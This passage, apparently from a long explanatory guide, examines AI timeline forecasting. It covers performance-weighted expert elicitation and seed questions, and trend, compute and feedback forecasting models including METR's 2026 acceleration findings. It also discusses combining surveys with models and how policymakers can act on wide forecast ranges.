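| Clara | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Clara gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten outcomes fell outside them, although only one should have. Without the cut-off, her weight would still be far below 1%, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Ben's narrower ranges make up for his lower calibration. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into a gap like the one between 0.83 and 0.39, because a few medians that happen to lie exactly on the outcome can produce one that size.

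The combined forecast for a target question is the weighted average of the experts' curves. The analyst can try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the cut-off that gives the best combined forecast on the seed questions. Sometimes this gives all the weight to one expert.

### How much performance weighting helps

Poor calibration is common among experts. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts reached a calibration score of 0.05. The researchers compared each method's central forecast with the average of the experts' medians and reported that performance weighting brought forecasts 58% closer to the truth.

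The ratio of squared errors was 2.48, and its square root is about 1.57, so the average of the medians was off by about 1.57 times as much as the performance-weighted forecast. The performance-weighted error was therefore about 37% smaller, not 58%.

The measured benefit of performance weighting also depends on the method it is compared with. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, then taking the median of the result, gave errors about 22% smaller than averaging their medians. Compared with that equally weighted pool, performance weighting reduced the error by about 18%. That gain is worthwhile, but an organiser who already publishes a pooled distribution should expect much less than the headline figure.

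Critics object that weights chosen to fit the seed questions will naturally do well on those questions. The 58% is open to this objection because Cooke and colleagues describe no held-out questions for it. They address the objection with a separate test, in which they set the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 in a study with ten seed questions. Performance weighting got the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies.

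On the held-out questions, the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for the alternative. The alternative's advantage came entirely from its narrower ranges. Some users would reasonably prefer the wider, equally weighted forecast for AI timelines, where a confident error could do harm.

Small changes to the seed questions can also change the weights drastically. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one split of the seed questions, and seven of those eight had no weight in some splits and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues concede that such a test supports the method in general but doesn't validate the particular weights a study uses.

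Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are consistently better than others or whether the differences are due to chance. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with no lasting skill. If real experts were no different, the actual panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better. Equal weights can still be the safer choice if the analyst has too few questions to tell who the better experts are, so Cooke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that equal weighting is refuted.

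### Seed questions for an AI panel

The ideal seed question asks for a prediction in the same field as the target question, and its answer is known soon after the survey. It should also have the same format as the target, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15.

LEAP already collects suitable forecasts, in the form of 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for quantities such as benchmark scores, data-centre capacity and the share of junior staff among new hires. These quantiles divide the possible outcomes into four equally likely intervals. With 20 questions, each interval should contain five outcomes, whereas each of Cooke's 5% tails would contain one.

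ESPAI is less suited to the method. Half of its respondents give probabilities that an event will happen by a set date, and event probabilities require many more seed questions than quantities do (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*). The evidence for performance weighting also comes from questions about quantities. Twenty extra questions would be hard to fit into a 15-minute survey, and Cooke and colleagues advise against using mass questionnaires to measure uncertainty.

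The calibration score treats every outcome as independent, so seed questions with related outcomes can distort an AI panel's weights. If 15 of 20 seed questions were about benchmarks in a year of rapid progress, the most optimistic members would get nearly all the weight, whether or not they had any lasting skill. A better set would have a few questions on each of several subjects, such as benchmarks, company revenue, electricity use, employment and regulation, with deadlines spread over several years.

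Good results over one year wouldn't prove that someone can predict when HLMI will arrive. An organiser could weight experts by past performance for questions a year or two ahead, and publish both the performance-weighted and equally weighted results for distant milestones. If the two dates for a milestone are close, the choice of weights hardly matters. If they are far apart, it is worth reading the highly weighted experts' written reasons before adopting their date.

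## Using surveys with forecasting models or in their place

A survey answer is a date or a probability without the reasoning behind it. A forecasting model consists of explicit assumptions and calculations, so anyone can change an assumption and see how much the forecast changes. But modellers choose many of their assumptions by judgement, and survey respondents have often read the models, so the two methods are less independent than they seem.

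### Three kinds of model

The simplest kind of model extends a measured trend until it reaches a required level. Many forecasters start from METR's time horizon for software tasks. The inputs are the current horizon, the time it takes to double and the horizon that the milestone requires. The output is a date:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) applied this method to a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR first estimated seven months, so horizons would grow 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its estimates in 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at tenfold a year and suggested a median of three years to AGI. Over five years, 3.3-fold growth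 multiplies the horizon by about 390, and tenfold growth multiplies it by 100,000. The post predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027.

Compute-based models estimate when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train a system of the required ability. Their inputs are the computation needed, the price of hardware, the growth in spending and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed. The output is a probability curve for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed from "biological anchors", such as the amount a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. In 2023, Epoch AI's Direct Approach replaced the anchors with scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with the computation used to train it.

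One inaccurate input can spoil such a model's forecast. A comment below Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their own predictions quotes a retrospective on Cotra's model by the blogger Scott Alexander. He found that Cotra had come close on spending and hardware prices but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%. Over ten years, algorithms would become about 14 times as efficient at the first rate and about 59,000 times as efficient at the second.

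The third kind of model adds a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The model's inputs include how much AI already helps programmers and how research effort turns into progress. In the model, AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments), and the automated researchers then improve their successors. The model gives a probability distribution for the date of each milestone and for the time between milestones.

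### Judgement inside the models

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the change, including new data from METR. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80% time horizon he required from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

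A rough calculation shows how much the last two changes matter. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and assumes 2,000 working hours a year and a steady trend.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 66 months to go | 48 months to go |
| 1 year | 57 months to go | 42 months to go |

Lowering the requirement brings the date forward by six to nine months, and the faster doubling time brings it forward by 16 to 18 months. The group's model is more complicated and lets growth speed up, so these figures don't show exactly how much each change contributed to the shift in its forecast. But they show that revising the required horizon, which nobody has measured, can move the date by more than half a year. Lifland used the same model with a doubling time of 4.5 months and some other different settings, and his median was mid-2030,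 two years after Kokotajlo's.

A model's forecast also depends on its structure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that changes to the model since April 2025, mostly in how it treats the automation of AI research, shifted the median forecast for full coding automation by roughly three to five years.

By August 2026, the group had lost some of its confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, they assume that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is 3 today and the doubling time is six months, it will be 5 in six months and 9 in a year.

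Still, the model, unlike a survey median, has assumptions that readers can change. Someone who thinks one year is too low a requirement can put three years back into it and get a new date.

### The November 2026 update

The group's forecasts moved again within three months. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

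In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It is more demanding than the automated coder, so the 2027 date isn't directly comparable with April's mid-2028 date for the automated coder.

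| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

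The dates lie within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all the methods rely on recent data about AI research, much of it from one company. A mistake in that data would shift several dates together.

The last method, keeping only the matching runs, is sound if the model is right and something unlikely happened, but the model may instead be wrong. Suppose an analyst had given the model an 80% chance of being broadly right, and that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance if the model is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. After seeing the speed-up, the analyst should put the probability that the model is wrong at 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04), or about 56%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

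Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He adds that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

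Other forecasters had also missed the acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, so a model's headline date can be as unstable as a survey's.

### Feeding survey answers into a model

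An analyst who trusts a model's structure but not its inputs can ask a panel for better ones. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. They replaced its default values for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and left most of its other inputs alone.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
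|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 62% to 347% | 23% to 58% | 41% to 70% |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% intervals. Hadshar's tables also contain a second, higher default range for algorithms, 124% to 462%, so anyone reusing the numbers should check them against the model.

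A simplified version of the model shows why the dates differ so much. Suppose a transformative system needs a billion times more effective computation than today's systems, which is nine powers of ten, and cheaper hardware adds 0.1 powers of ten a year. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, spending adds 0.204 a year and algorithms add 0.43, for a total of about 0.73, so the increase takes 12 years. At the superforecasters' midpoints, spending adds 0.036 and algorithms add 0.145, for a total of about 0.28, so it takes 32 years. Slower progress in algorithms explains more of the gap here than slower growth in spending, but in the real model spending growth matters most, closely followed by algorithms.

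These inputs have proved inaccurate. Some tournament teams wrote that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years. If spending grew by 11% a year from $35 million in 2024, the largest training run would cost about $65 million in 2030. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, with 34% annual growth from $60 million in 2023, it would cost about $465 million. Alexander credits Cotra with roughly predicting the enormous data-centre construction of recent years, which the superforecasters' figures don't allow for.

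The tournament questions also didn't quite match the model's inputs. The model needs the rate of improvement across language and vision algorithms, but the tournament forecasters predicted the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures. That efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 72% a year. Some forecasters expected slower gains because researchers were losing interest in ImageNet and nobody was submitting new entries to its leaderboard. That is a good reason to forecast slower gains on ImageNet, but it is little evidence about language models.

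Hadshar also had to infer growth rates from the 5% and 95% quantiles of forecasts for different years, which can make the range too narrow. If both quantiles rise tenfold between 2024 and 2050, they imply the same growth rate, so the inferred rate has no range, however unsure the forecasters are. It is much safer to ask the panel for quantiles of the yearly growth rate that the model uses.

Staff surveys can also supply inputs. METR used informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, in which users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues get their mid-2028 date by extending self-reports like these, which they warn may be too optimistic. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, so an organiser should compare some answers with timed work.

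### When a panel rejects the model's result

The XPT forecasters also answered a direct question about transformative AI, defined in the survey as a year in which world GDP rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Superforecasters gave this a median chance of 3.75% by 2070, and experts gave it 16%. With each group's own forecasts as inputs, the Direct Approach gives 53% for superforecasters and 65% for experts.

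By these numbers, most of the disagreement with Epoch AI was not about spending or algorithms. For superforecasters, changing those inputs lowers the chance by 2070 from 76% to 53%, or 23 points. The other 49 points, from 53% to 3.75%, must come from something else. For experts, the inputs account for 11 points and other factors for 49.

Part of the remainder surely comes from the definition, because the model estimates when developers can afford to train a powerful enough system, but GDP will not jump until businesses use it. Forecasters may also have thought that a transformative system needs far more computation than Epoch AI assumed, or that more computation won't be enough. The direct answers also have problems, since superforecasters in the main tournament gave a 2.75% chance of such growth by 2100, which is lower than the chance they later gave for 2070.

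A survey can serve as an outside check on a model, but a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The superforecasters had a poor record of forecasting AI benchmark results, which is a reason not to use their 3.75% to correct the model.

The check works best if the survey asks for something the model also produces. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked forecasters about AI progress becoming three times as fast during some two-year period before 2029, so that progress that took a year between 2018 and 2024 would take four months. METR measured progress in effective compute. This is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computation to match a later system using the earlier system's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If a later system uses four times the computation and its algorithms are five times as efficient, that factor is 20. A model of AI research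 speeding itself up can produce the same quantity, so an analyst can compare the model's results directly with the forecasts.

### Weighting models and forecasting within scenarios

A panel can also judge how much to trust each of several models. For a 2023 literature review, Epoch AI's staff rated published models and forecasts of transformative AI, then used the ratings as weights in a linear pool, with models in place of experts.

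A panel that assigns weights to forecasting models needs to know which models are related. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If a panel gave one third of the weight to each of these two models and one third to an unrelated model, the AI Futures approach would get two thirds of the weight. It is better to divide the weight among families of models first, then within each family. Panellists should also be able to reserve some weight for the possibility that every model on the list is badly wrong, and say what they would expect in that case.

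Surveys and models share sources too. Some XPT teams said their higher spending forecasts followed Cotra's. When an analyst averages a survey with a model that the respondents have read, the model influences the result more than its stated weight suggests.

Another way to combine surveys and models is to use a model to estimate how likely each scenario is and a survey to estimate what would follow from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey suits this well because economists gave economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, as well as overall forecasts. Economists know more about employment than about AI research, and the conditional questions let them answer without predicting how the technology will progress.

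For example, the economists expect a labour force participation rate of 55% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Suppose they expected 59% otherwise. They give rapid progress a 14% chance, so their overall forecast would be 0.14 × 55% + 0.86 × 59%, or about 58.4%. An analyst who trusts a more aggressive model and gives rapid progress a 60% chance would get a forecast of 56.6%. The calculation is exact for averages and approximate for medians.

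This works only if the scenarios match. The institute's rapid scenario includes robots that can assist in any home or factory, so a model's probability that AI research will be automated by 2030 can't be used as the probability of that scenario. The institute's respondents also estimated how six policies would change growth and participation, both overall and under rapid progress, which brings the survey closer to the choice a government faces.

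### Guesses without a trusted model

For many questions no model is reliable enough to trust much, so the survey has to be used by itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who criticise exaggerated claims about AI, object to basing policy on such answers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that human extinction caused by AI has neither. That leaves personal judgement, which they say looks more scientific than it is when given as a number. They also hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They were writing about extinction, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no past cases to count either.

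Grace answers this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that researchers' guesses are informative even if they are unreliable. For example, people had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax, and the survey showed this was false. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on the size of its benefits and harms. She would prefer a trustworthy model, but without one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

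Grace's first argument is stronger because it doesn't require any forecast to be accurate. The survey only has to measure what researchers believe, and it does that reasonably well. Her second argument shows that officials have to guess, but not that a survey's number is good enough to set the size of a policy. Whether it is good enough depends on how precise the number has to be.

A safety rule that would certainly prevent a catastrophe, at a cost of 0.5% of the damage, is worth having if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.5%. In the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the middle half of the answers to the extinction question ran from 1% to 25%. All of these answers would justify the rule, so the exact number hardly matters. If the rule cost 12% of the damage, some of these answers would justify it and others would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would then be decisive,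 because nobody can show that 15% is a better estimate than 5%.

Grace concedes much of this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and would often rather they prompted urgent, more dedicated analysis than have anyone act on the exact figures. The objection is also weaker for questions that resolve within a few years, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

### What policymakers can do with a wide range

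*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of AGI forecasting methods by the research organisation RAND, advises officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Language models drafted the review, and human researchers directed and checked it. RAND wants governments to treat short AI timelines the way defence planners treat possible attacks. Defence planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and not yet well covered, and they prepare for them without first agreeing on their probability.

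RAND also recommends explicit triggers for reconsidering a plan. For example, any plan that assumes long timelines should be reviewed if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if more than 50% of AI research is substantially automated. Safety and security measures should follow changes in what AI can do, and help for workers can follow changes in the labour market. Investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline.

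A trigger needs resolution criteria, just as a forecasting question does. "Substantially automated" could refer to tasks, working hours or the value of results, and each would cross 50% at a different time. AI companies hold most of the data, and RAND wants them to develop common measures of how far AI automates their research. Without an agreement on what to publish, outsiders may learn little, as Anthropic's redactions show.

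RAND's other complaint is that officials can't tell from a forecast such as "a 20% chance" whether anything they do would change it. It recommends conditional questions, such as how timelines would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy. These questions are useful, but respondents may read more into the condition than the organiser intends. For example, forecasters may expect AI sooner in a world with strict regulation because they think only alarming progress would have led governments to regulate. The organiser should ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy now, with everything else unchanged.

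The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, presents a range in words. It lists as plausible outcomes a slowdown or plateau in progress up to 2030, continued progress at the current pace, and dramatic acceleration. This keeps readers from fixing on one year. But without probabilities, a finance ministry can't tell whether dramatic acceleration deserves a contingency plan or most of the budget, so it would still have to look at surveys and models.

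In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

### When a survey and a model disagree by decades

Suppose a policy analyst has the 2024 ESPAI result, which gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, and a model that predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The analyst could proceed as follows.

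1. Write out both definitions. HLMI covers every task, including physical work, while the superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research. Someone could consistently expect the researcher in 2027 and HLMI in 2042, so part of the gap may not be a disagreement. The open question is how long the second milestone would take after the first.

2. Compare the dates of the evidence. The ESPAI panel answered in December 2024, almost two years before METR's report on Anthropic. If possible, ask a few researchers again, or look for a recent survey with a similar question.

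3. Turn both forecasts into overall probabilities for the year that matters to the decision. If the model gives 60% by 2030 assuming no deliberate slowdown, and the analyst sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone past 2030, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%.

4. Put the panel's assumptions into the model. If the dates move close together, the dispute is about inputs such as spending, and better data may settle it. If they stay far apart, as in the XPT, the dispute is about definitions or the model's structure.

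5. List the inputs that the modellers chose by judgement and change them one at a time. Check what the model predicted for events that have since happened, and whether its authors adjusted it afterwards. For the survey, compare the results for different question wordings in the same way.

6. Work out how much weight the model needs before the decision changes. Suppose the survey implies a 10% chance by 2030, the model implies 45%, and a programme costs $24 million and would save $100 million if the milestone arrives by then. The programme pays off above a 24% chance. With a weight of w on the model, the combined chance is 10% + w × 35%, which reaches 24% when w is 0.4. The analyst doesn't have to find the correct weight, only decide whether the model deserves more or less than 40%.

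7. If that is too close to call, look for a smaller step that keeps the larger one possible, such as drafting a law or training staff before funding the whole programme.

8. Publish both forecasts, the weight and the reasons for it. Set a date for the next review and name the observations that would bring it forward.
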